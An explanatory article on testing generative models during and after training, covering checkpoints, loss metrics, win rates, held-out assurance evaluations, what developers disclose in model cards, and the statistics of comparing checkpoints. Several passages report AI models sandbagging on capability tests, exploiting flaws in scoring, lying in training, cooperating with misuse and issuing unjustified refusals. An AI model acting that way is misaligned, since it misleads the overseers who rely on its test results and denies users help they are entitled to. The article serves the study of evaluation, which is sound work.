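# Testing Generative Models During and After Training with Automated Metrics and Human Ratings

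## What is measured while a generative model is trained

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video. Its developers train it by running an algorithm that uses a very large body of examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it produces. Training a large model takes weeks or months and can cost millions of dollars, so developers check its progress by saving copies along the way and scoring them. They use the scores to decide what to do next. They also test the finished model, then start again with the next version.

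Some of the scores are automated metrics, which a computer calculates without anyone judging the output. Others are human ratings, in which a person reads, watches or listens to the model's output and grades it, or picks the better of two outputs. Most of the examples below involve language models, which produce text.

### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. Each adjustment, made over a batch that may hold millions of tokens, is a training step. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training in following instructions. Post-training supplies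 it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the algorithm makes similar responses more likely.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a timetable for training a model with 32 billion parameters. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days. Base-model training then continued with a day and a half of "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including a good deal of maths, code and question answering, and about a day on long documents to extend the length of input the model could handle. Post-training took roughly nine days. It began with two days of supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses,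 and then about five days of reinforcement learning. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

The sequence of training stages varies between models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss family of open models whose developers continued pretraining the previous generation, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion one. Only the smaller model then went through a last alignment stage. Image and video generators learn a different prediction task, often removing noise that the algorithm has added to a picture, but their developers also save and test intermediate copies.

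### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. *Rewriting History* (2025), a study of how pretraining data affect a model's behaviour, notes that resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, a running record of the training algorithm's recent adjustments. Full checkpoints are therefore large. The system described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) saved a full checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps during pretraining, and one of 14.5 terabytes every two steps during reinforcement learning. The team chose these intervals by weighing the overhead of saving against the training time that a crash would wipe out. Checkpoints can also be used for testing, which needs only the parameters, and a team can select a few of the saved copies to test.

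### One monitoring cycle

A team that tests a checkpoint every 10,000 steps during pretraining first has to move it off the machines doing the training. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for a Polish language model. The team ran the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) on a separate group of computers while training continued, so they could notice trouble without waiting for a full pass through the data. Separating testing from training matters more in reinforcement learning, where the machines that could run the test are often busy generating training data. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes post-training software with an option in which the training program passes on a snapshot for testing and keeps training. If the score comes back several steps late, the software logs it against the step whose parameters it measured.

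Next the checkpoint has to run correctly on the test machines, which often means converting it to another file format, a step where mistakes are easy to make. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that its test program had switched off a setting that governs how the model tracks each token's position. The reference program had the same setting switched off, so agreement between the two did not show that the trained model was running correctly. The paper discarded those results. It then required the converted checkpoint to match the original program exactly on full-length inputs, and it trusted comparisons only after a late checkpoint beat an early one by more than five standard errors.

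The checkpoint then answers the same prompts as every earlier checkpoint, under the same settings, because small differences can change the scores. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how teams manage reinforcement learning runs, cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which reasoning scores changed with prompt formatting, software configuration and the rules for sampling the model's output.

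The team compares each checkpoint's scores with those of earlier checkpoints and of a reference model, which may be the previous release or the last version the team accepted. *How2Everything* (2026), which builds a benchmark from how-to procedures on the web, reports such scores for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose at every listed checkpoint, from 0.09 at step 9,000 to 10.43 at the end of the main pretraining run. The 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 1.51 to 1.49 late in pretraining, recovered to 1.59, rose to 6.39 after midtraining and fell to 5.96 after post-training. The first drop is too small to justify stopping a run. The second is harder to judge, because any score computed on a limited set of prompts carries sampling error, which the section on statistics covers.

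If the maths score in the imaginary run fell from 41 to 36 over two tests while everything else held steady, the monitoring software would flag it and somebody would read the transcripts. The model may have solved the problems but written its answers in a form that the scoring program fails to recognise, in which case the test is at fault. It may be breaking off halfway or repeating itself, or it may have become worse at maths. Ociepa and colleagues write that in their experience a benchmark score that declines over time usually indicates a problem in the data, and that the damage is rarely reversible. Faulty hardware is another possible cause. According to Google's first technical report on its Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), chips that corrupt calculations without raising any error could affect training at Gemini's scale every week or two.

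The team then presumably continues training unchanged in most cases, but it can also change the data. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to how it trained its SmolLM3 model, recommends watching for a skill that stalls while others improve, and adding better maths data, for example, if maths has stalled. The Hugging Face team could first test such a change with little compute by briefly training a checkpoint from the main run (at 7 trillion tokens, for example) on the altered data mixture.

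The remaining option is to return to an earlier checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, records 43 such rollbacks in about 1.1 million steps of training the 7-billion-parameter model. The longest discarded 22,124 steps, or 2 percent of the run. The 3.7-billion-parameter model needed only one rollback, of 453 steps. Sometimes no checkpoint is worth returning to. SmolLM3 was performing below expectations after 1 trillion tokens. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the cause was a bug that gave the same random seed to processors that should each have had their own. The bug had been there from the first step, so the team restarted the run.

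Testing adds to the time and computing that training requires. For Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning ran for 36 hours, and the team then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues note that evaluation takes a larger share of the computing in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

### The basic measures

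The cheapest score is a by-product of training itself. Cross-entropy loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so lower is better.

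Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture than the loss. Here it is e^1.39, or about 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Both figures depend on how the model's tokenizer cuts up text. Suppose the three tokens above cover 12 bytes, which for plain English means 12 characters. A second model cuts the same 12 bytes into six shorter tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity 2, which looks far better. But both models gave the whole text the same probability, 1/64. Bits per byte removes the illusion:

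bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

This comes to 0.5 for both models. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of a contest to train very small language models, gives real figures for two vocabularies. One of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 tokens covers about 3.7. The contest's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte with the small vocabulary, equivalent to a loss of about 2.04. With the larger vocabulary, the same bits per byte would mean a loss of about 3.14.

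Loss also depends on the text it is computed on. When the K2-Horizon developers switched their flagship model to a new data mixture after 210,000 steps, losses from before and after the switch were no longer comparable. For this reason developers also compute a validation loss on a fixed collection of text that they keep out of training. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes the one used for Olmo 3, which has 18,523 documents from sources that include web pages, books, Reddit, Wikipedia and computer code. Even a fixed text gives only a partial view. In one run in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that pass their input through the same layers several times, doubling the training from 419 billion to 839 billion tokens brought no measurable improvement on Wikipedia articles. Bits per byte stayed the same to three decimals, and perplexity per word went from 14.69 to 14.71.

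Accuracy is the share of benchmark questions that the model gets right. With 292 correct answers out of 400, it is 73 percent. Unlike loss, accuracy gives a near miss no more credit than a wild guess. As a compromise between the two measures, Ettinger and colleagues compute bits per byte on the correct answer to each question for small models. This score can improve while the model still gets the question wrong.

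When a request has no single correct answer, as many don't, developers use a side-by-side comparison, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. If a new checkpoint wins 96 of 200 comparisons against the old one, loses 74 and ties 30, its win rate is (96 + 15) / 200, or 55.5 percent.

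A win rate describes one pair of models. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many models on one scale. If one model's rating is D points above another's, its expected win rate is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so equal ratings imply 50 percent and a lead of 100 points implies 64 percent. The 55.5 percent above corresponds to a lead of about 38 points. In the chess procedure, each result moves a rating by K × (result − E), where K is a constant and the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. With K at 32, a win between equals adds 16 points. Only differences between ratings mean anything, and the scale assumes that strength is a single quantity. If model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of Elo ratings can express it.

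Developers of image generators also use image-specific measures, such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

### Rules, model judges and people

All these measures except loss and those closely related to it require a way to judge whether an output is right, or better than another. A program can apply a fixed rule, such as checking the final number in a maths answer or running the model's code against tests. A second AI model with instructions on what to look for can also judge the output, as can a person.

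The Gemini report includes all three kinds of task. During pretraining, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts and an automatic classifier to track how toxic the model's continuations were. The average score stayed around 6 percent. People checked each response for factual accuracy by hand and found inaccuracies in 7.9 percent of responses from a version of Gemini Pro without special training for factuality, and in 3.4 percent from the final version. Another automatic test measured whether the model admitted that it could not answer unanswerable questions.

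Developers use more than one source of judgement because each has different weaknesses. Rules are fast and consistent, but they work only where someone can define in advance what counts as correct. People can judge tone, usefulness or beauty, which is usually what the developer cares about, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. A model judge can grade thousands of open-ended answers overnight, but its grades are useful only as far as they match those of the people it replaces. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that, during the development of Gemini Ultra, Google's teams used automated classifiers built to imitate human raters because the tests were too many and came too fast for people alone.

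### Development and assurance evaluations

A team that tests its model every few thousand steps and acts on the results will fit the model to the test over time. To avoid this, Google divided its testing into two parts, and the terms for them date from the 2023 Gemini report.

Development evaluations, in that report, are for "'hill-climbing' throughout training and fine-tuning". Hill-climbing, a term from optimization, means making a change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. A revised version of the report dropped the phrase about hill-climbing and described development evaluations as a means of "improving on responsibility criteria". These evaluations covered helpfulness, safety and factuality, and the Gemini team either designed them or took them from academic benchmarks. Assurance evaluations are for governance and review. A group outside the development team runs them, usually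 at the end of a major milestone or training run. That group keeps the test data strictly separate and gives the developers only high-level findings.

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they separate development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Development evaluations, which the team may run regularly, show how its checkpoints are doing against a given safety policy. Assurance evaluations are "arm's-length" tests on prompts that the developers cannot see, and they inform the decision to release. The separation guards against contamination, where test questions get into the training data, and against Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

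How well this separation works depends on where the prompts come from. For the text safety tests, the Gemini team had a language model generate a pool of hostile prompts in 12 languages, starting from examples that human testers had collected and verified. The team then split the pool into a development set and an assurance set. Testing on the assurance set would probably reveal a model tuned to the particular prompts in the development set, but any kind of request missing from the pool would be missing from both sets. To find such gaps, Google relied on outside groups that designed their own tests.

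The scheme began with safety policies. Google now recommends it to outside developers who build on its models, with development evaluations used to check progress towards launch criteria. The Gemini model cards use the same two terms from 2025 on. The terms apply just as well to tests of ability, where the team also needs some scores to guide its decisions and others that it has not used for that purpose.

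## What developers disclose about their testing during training

Outsiders rarely see the scores that a company collects while it trains a model. They see what the company publishes around the release, which is usually a model card or system card that describes the model and reports selected tests, and sometimes a longer technical report. Developers write these documents about their own work and choose what to include. A card is good evidence that a kind of test exists and that the developer will publicly vouch for the result. It is weaker evidence of how often the developer ran the test, and it seldom includes what the developer did about a bad score.

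Missing results are harder to interpret. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public commitments. After a card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that its lateness and gaps suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before the release. The card was also consistent with another explanation he raised, that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users.

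Developers also publish only a small part of their test results. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has headings for fewer than 40 benchmarks, though other chapters add tests of safety and hacking ability.

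### Google's model cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "Training/Development Evaluations" first among its safety evaluations. Google describes these as automated and human evaluations that it carries out "continuously throughout and after the model's training", but it does not say how often it runs them, how many checkpoints it tests, or how it divides the work between people and automated systems. The results that follow are all automated, and each gives only the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without showing how scores changed during training.

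Violations of Google's safety policies fell by 10.4 percentage points on text prompts, but rose by 0.2 points on the multilingual test and by 3.1 points when the prompt included an image. The tone of the model's refusals improved by 7.9 points. Unjustified refusals, in which the model turns down a borderline request it could have answered safely, rose by 3.7 points.

The first and last of those figures are best read together, because a model can break fewer rules by refusing more requests. Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro improved on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low". The rate of unjustified refusals went up. It may still be low, but the card omits the actual rate.

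The card also omits the level of every other score. Google calls its figures "absolute" percentage changes, meaning that it subtracts one rate from the other. A fall of 10.4 points would remove nearly nine-tenths of the violations if Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules on 12 percent of the test prompts, but only about a quarter if it broke them on 40 percent. Developers often fill safety tests with prompts meant to provoke violations, so a high starting rate is possible. The card doesn't give the number of prompts either, so a reader cannot judge whether a rise of 0.2 points is more than chance.

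Google writes that it expects the automated scores to vary, so people then review the flagged outputs for "egregious or dangerous material". For Gemini 3 Pro, it found that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A false positive is an acceptable response that the automated grader marked as a violation, while responses in the second group are real but mild violations. If most of the flagged image outputs were false positives, the 3.1-point rise may be weak evidence about the model, but if most were mild violations, the model got somewhat worse. Google reports the two groups together, without counts, and "overwhelmingly" leaves room for a few egregious violations.

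A review of flagged outputs can find those that the grader flagged wrongly, but it cannot find violations that the grader missed, because reviewers see only the flagged outputs. Google says it keeps refining its automated tests to reduce both kinds of error.

The next cards follow the same format. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026 and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* in August 2026. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

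| Automated test | Better if | 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | lower | −10.4 | +0.10 | +1.17 |
| Violations, multilingual | lower | +0.2 | +0.11 | −0.48 |
| Violations, image prompts | lower | +3.1 | −0.33 | no change |
| Tone of refusals | higher | +7.9 | +0.02 | −0.47 |
| Unjustified refusals | lower | +3.7 | −0.08 | +0.84 |

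The small changes in the last two columns are unsurprising, since Google built each of those models from the one it is compared with, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was a new model. More surprisingly, Google summarized the February figures by writing that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" its predecessor on both safety and tone, although two of the three violation rates had risen slightly and tone had improved by only two hundredths of a point. The sentence a few lines down about consistency with the earlier assessment describes the results better. In August Google wrote that Gemini 3.7 Flash performed "similarly" to its predecessor, which is fair. That card is also easier to read, because Google now states beside each figure which direction is better.

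Some wording carries over from one card to the next. A footnote in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison model, and one in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card names Gemini 3 Flash, although the tables compare with later models. The sentence about the manual review is identical in all three cards. The three reviews may have had the same result, but a count of flagged outputs would be more informative than a repeated sentence, which developers could easily leave in by default.

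Results are also hard to compare across a series of cards. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reported 1.35 points fewer text violations than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding the 1.17-point rise reported in August would put Gemini 3.7 Flash almost level with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google warns against this kind of sum because it revises the tests between cards, so the results are "not directly comparable" with earlier ones. Revising a test is often right, especially when its grader makes mistakes, but it makes slow decline difficult to see from outside. If five releases in a row each added half a point of violations, every card could truthfully report performance similar to the previous model's, even though the total rise would be 2.5 points. Releases are now frequent enough for this to matter. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index, gives dates of 21 July, 13 August and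 2 September 2026 for three successive Flash models. Google could solve the problem by also running the new tests on an old model and publishing the result.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) compares two versions of one model, dated 25 March and 6 May, with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text violations were 7.0 points below the older model's in the March version and 8.6 points below in the May version. The gap widened from 0.8 to 2.8 points for image prompts but narrowed slightly, from 2.14 to 1.87 points, in the multilingual results. The largest change was in following instructions while remaining safe, where the lead over the older model grew from 4.3 to 10.9 points.

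The same card lists scores on eleven ability benchmarks for the versions before and after the six-week update. The two that test writing and editing code improved, with LiveCodeBench rising from 70.4 to 75.6 percent. The other nine all fell, mostly by a point or two, including one on fixing real software problems. The largest drops were 3.8 points on a test of image understanding and 3.7 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, where 3.7 points is about one problem. Google described the versions as similar overall, with a significant improvement in code. Any one of the nine drops could be noise, but together they look more like a small general decline that accompanied better coding, although the benchmarks overlap in what they measure and so are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

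In the May 2025 card, Google also lists assurance evaluations, in which people outside the development team test the model. It writes that it holds back the prompts for these tests "to prevent overfitting". Google's Responsibility and Safety Council used the results to help decide whether to release the model. Evaluators tested the March version across Google's safety policies but assessed the May update only for child safety.

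Six months later, the Gemini 3 Pro card has no item called assurance evaluations. It lists development evaluations, human red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release. The human red teamers now "sit outside of the model development team" and pass only high-level findings back to it, as the assurance evaluators did. The new card omits the statement about held-back prompts, which was the most useful sentence in the May card for judging whether the development team could have tuned the model to the test. Google may have renamed the assurance evaluations, folded them into red teaming or stopped part of them, and the card doesn't make clear which.

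Google has moved to a much longer document for its newest generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long and organised by type of risk. It has sections on outside testing, on whether the model recognises that it is being tested or underperforms on purpose, and on cheating and overreach. It covers safety training under mitigations.

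### A training curve from Bielik

Smaller developers with open models sometimes publish details that the Gemini model cards omit. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) includes a graph of the Polish model's average benchmark score at successive checkpoints. The developers trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, saved checkpoints at fixed intervals and scored them on a Polish and an English set of benchmarks. The tests ran on separate computers, as they had for the previous Bielik model.

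The team tests in two languages because of how the model was built. The team started with an existing model, Mistral 7B, enlarged it by duplicating layers, and continued training on data in which slightly more than half the documents were Polish. This kind of training can improve performance in the new language while worsening it in the old one, and a single average could hide the decline. The team treats a marked drop in either set of scores as an early sign of wider problems.

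Ociepa and colleagues repeat their earlier remark that falling scores usually indicate bad data and seldom recover. The remark is a little more credible now that it also draws on a second large model, trained on a corpus five times the size, but it is still a practitioner's judgement. The team does not report how many declines it saw, how it traced them to the data or how long it waited for a recovery, and a team that stops a run when scores fall will see few recoveries. The remark is persuasive enough as a reason to investigate early, because an investigation takes little time compared with weeks of wasted training.

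The team used the checkpoint scores to select the model as well as to detect problems. At the end of each of the three pretraining stages, it took the recent checkpoints with the highest benchmark scores and merged them in various combinations by averaging their parameters. It then tested the merged models on the same benchmarks and continued training from the best one. Some of the chosen checkpoints will have scored well partly by luck, so the same benchmarks will slightly overstate the merged model's ability.

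### Snapshots at xAI and Anthropic

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) resembles Google's in one respect. The company writes that it evaluated the model's safety "throughout its training process", and then reports results for the final checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. But it publishes the rates themselves, for the new model and its predecessors, so a reader can see both the size of a change and where it started. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie, the rate of dishonesty fell from 43 percent for Grok 4 to 27 percent. In an automated audit that used simulated conversations, the rate at which the model endorsed a user's delusions fell from 4 to 2 percent.

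In that audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of scenarios when the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before a conversation) encouraged it, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4 and 20 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI calls the increase a side effect of better obedience to system prompts. If so, which is plausible, it illustrates why developers test many behaviours at once, because training that improves one can damage another by the same mechanism. A team that tracked only ordinary chat would have missed the increase, since cooperation with misuse there had fallen from 19 to 14 percent.

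The text of the xAI card, like Google's, needs checking against its tables. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, a set of questions about genetic cloning, but in the table the model scores 67 percent and people score 60 percent.

Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and reports on the final one unless it specifies otherwise, according to its card for Mythos 5.1, which shares its parameters with the more restricted Fable 5.1. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which is useful for finding out what the model can do when it does not refuse. Besides running fixed tests, Anthropic reviews the training data, and the card has a section on cases where the model showed awareness of being graded, exploited flaws in the scoring or lied during reinforcement learning. The card's successor has a section on this too, according to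 the outline that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Reading what a model does in training can reveal habits that nobody thought to test for. But the tasks, unlike those in a benchmark, change as training proceeds, so a change in the rate of cheating may come from the tasks and not from the model.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a pool that included two partly trained snapshots as well as the final model, and had a model grade them. Pooling the snapshots makes the check more likely to catch sandbagging that came and went during training, but does not by itself show a trend. The method also depends on the model sometimes revealing its intention in its visible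 reasoning. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it. Mowshowitz replies that this could stop being true just when it matters most.

Anthropic discloses regressions more openly than most developers, and occasionally reports how it responded. In June 2026 it found that Mythos 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer service, and left the correction in training to future models. This is a reasonable response to a regression found late, since a new prompt takes effect at once and more training could disturb other behaviour. However, the change protects only people who use claude.ai. Companies that build on the model write their own system prompts, so they get the model without this fix.

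Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (late September 2026) reports that, in long conversations, the model handled requests related to biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, and requests related to surveillance and influence operations worse. Its results on election integrity were slightly lower, but Anthropic notes that the difference was within the margin of error, while Google's safety tables include no such qualification.

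Outside evaluators often have to test an early snapshot rather than the released model. xAI gave its external testers an early version of Grok 4.20. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Early access gives a developer time to act on the findings, but further training can undo a result in either direction, and the published summary may then describe a model that nobody uses. METR's independence also had limits. It worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

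### When developers test for dangerous capabilities

Developers schedule tests of whether a model can help with weapons, hacking or automated AI research separately from other tests, partly because they are expensive. Many need experts to attempt a task with the model or to grade what it wrote. Developers therefore cannot run the full set on every checkpoint and need a rule for when to run it.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a significant risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold below each level as a safety margin. It writes in the May 2025 card that the threshold is low enough that, if the current model stays under it, models developed before the next regular test should stay under the critical level. Google DeepMind tests "at a fixed cadence" and also when it detects a significant jump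 in capability.

If a capability score can rise by at most g points a month and tests are T months apart, the alert threshold must be at least g × T points below the critical level. For example, if the critical level is 60 points, progress is at most 5 points a month and tests come every four months, the alert threshold can be no higher than 40. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, a model that scored 39 at one test could reach 60 in a little over two months, before the next test. The developer would then have to test more often or lower the threshold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives neither the interval between tests nor an estimate of g, so outsiders cannot check whether the margin is wide enough.

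The weakest part of this scheme is its assumption that capabilities rise fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Google's provision for tests after a jump helps only if some cheaper test detects the jump first. This is one practical reason to run ordinary benchmarks throughout training, even where they give little direct evidence of danger.

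Google DeepMind has used its alert threshold most for hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold in spring 2025, and the company responded by planning to test more often and speed up protections. When it updated the model in May, it repeated some of the hacking tests and none of the other tests in its table. The March and May versions each solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. By November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 in what appears to be the same set, and none of the 13 in a new, harder set. Without the new set, the test could have measured almost no further progress. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level.

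Once a model has passed an alert threshold, Google can no longer rely on the original reasoning for later models and has to test each one directly. It ran additional hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro for this reason. By August 2026, even Gemini 3.7 Flash, from the cheaper Flash line, had reached the alert threshold for hacking.

The model had also reached one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests, some experts obtained accurate and usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind still placed it below the critical level, because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. Both reasons are sensible, but how much weight to give each is a judgement, and the card contains no number at which Google DeepMind would have decided differently.

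In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, teams with access to the model wrote plans for demanding biological tasks. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that a series of small increases, each judged acceptable, would give warning of a real change. Tests like these probably can't avoid human ratings, but a developer could still write down in advance what rating would cross the threshold.

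The earliest frameworks used more mechanical triggers for testing, based on increases in effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase, including partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, required them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the first version of Google's framework to May 2024, when the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

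A trigger of this kind is easy to audit, and it forces developers to test unfinished models. It works less well when much of the progress comes from post-training, which can improve a model's abilities with relatively little computing. OpenAI's April 2025 revision required testing of new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a danger threshold. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it has committed to "regularly evaluate" its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. Such wording adapts better to new training methods, but it gives outsiders less to check.

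Under European rules, developers are again expected to give specifics, though mainly to the regulator. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, and Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers it. Developers who sign the chapter on safety and security agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, with a full assessment before the model goes on the market and lighter evaluations at trigger points. They choose and justify these points, which may be based on training compute, stage of development or time. For their most capable models, they also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. Developers include the trigger points in a framework they submit to the same office, so European officials may hold the testing schedules that the public cards leave out.

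## The statistics of repeated testing

Any score on a limited set of questions is an estimate, and another equally suitable set would have given a slightly different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains how to calculate the size of this error for language models. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. Developers want to know how the model would do on that population.

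### The error in a single score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Each answer scores 1 or 0, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the average of n answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

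standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 60 percent on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.24/1,000), or about 1.5 points. About 95 percent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so a measured 60 percent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 57 to 63 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a model whose true accuracy is 85 percent has a standard error of 6.5 points. The 3.7-point drop on that test after Google's May 2025 update is smaller than that, so it is unremarkable on its own.

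The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. The reading test DROP has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this with Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats its maths problems in several languages.

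Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question four times halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

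Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, as a way to get the same benefit with less computation. In a true-or-false version of the example, removing all randomness leaves the total variance unchanged but turns all of it into data noise, which repeats cannot reduce.

### Comparing checkpoints item by item

Suppose one checkpoint gets 60 percent on 1,000 questions and a later one gets 58.5. Each score has a standard error of about 1.55 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.55² + 1.55²), or about 2.2 points. The later score is therefore 0.7 standard errors lower (z = 0.7), a drop that often occurs by chance.

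But both checkpoints answered the same questions, and luck in the choice of questions affected both. If the later checkpoint lost 40 questions that the earlier one had got right and gained 25 others, the remaining 935 had the same result both times and contribute nothing to the difference. With b losses and c gains, the paired standard error is

√((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³)

which comes to 0.8 points here. The same fall of 1.5 points is now 1.9 standard errors.

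*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact form of this comparison, based on McNemar's 1947 test. If the two checkpoints are equally good, each changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of 40 or more losses in 65 tosses is about 4 percent. That justifies reading the 40 lost answers but hardly justifies rolling back a training run.

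The Amazon team tried the method on models that engineers had altered to run more efficiently, using a total of 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Running the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B a second time changed the result on 1.3 percent of the questions because of tiny rounding errors. Hardware or software changes that should have made no difference changed up to 2.8 percent of results. The test correctly flagged none of these changes.

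A version that did some of its calculations at lower precision lost 0.79 points. The test had so many questions that chance would produce such a drop only about twice in 100,000 tries. About 9 percent of this version's results had changed. Nearly as many had changed in another low-precision version, but its gains and losses balanced, so the number of changed results is a poor sign of decline by itself.

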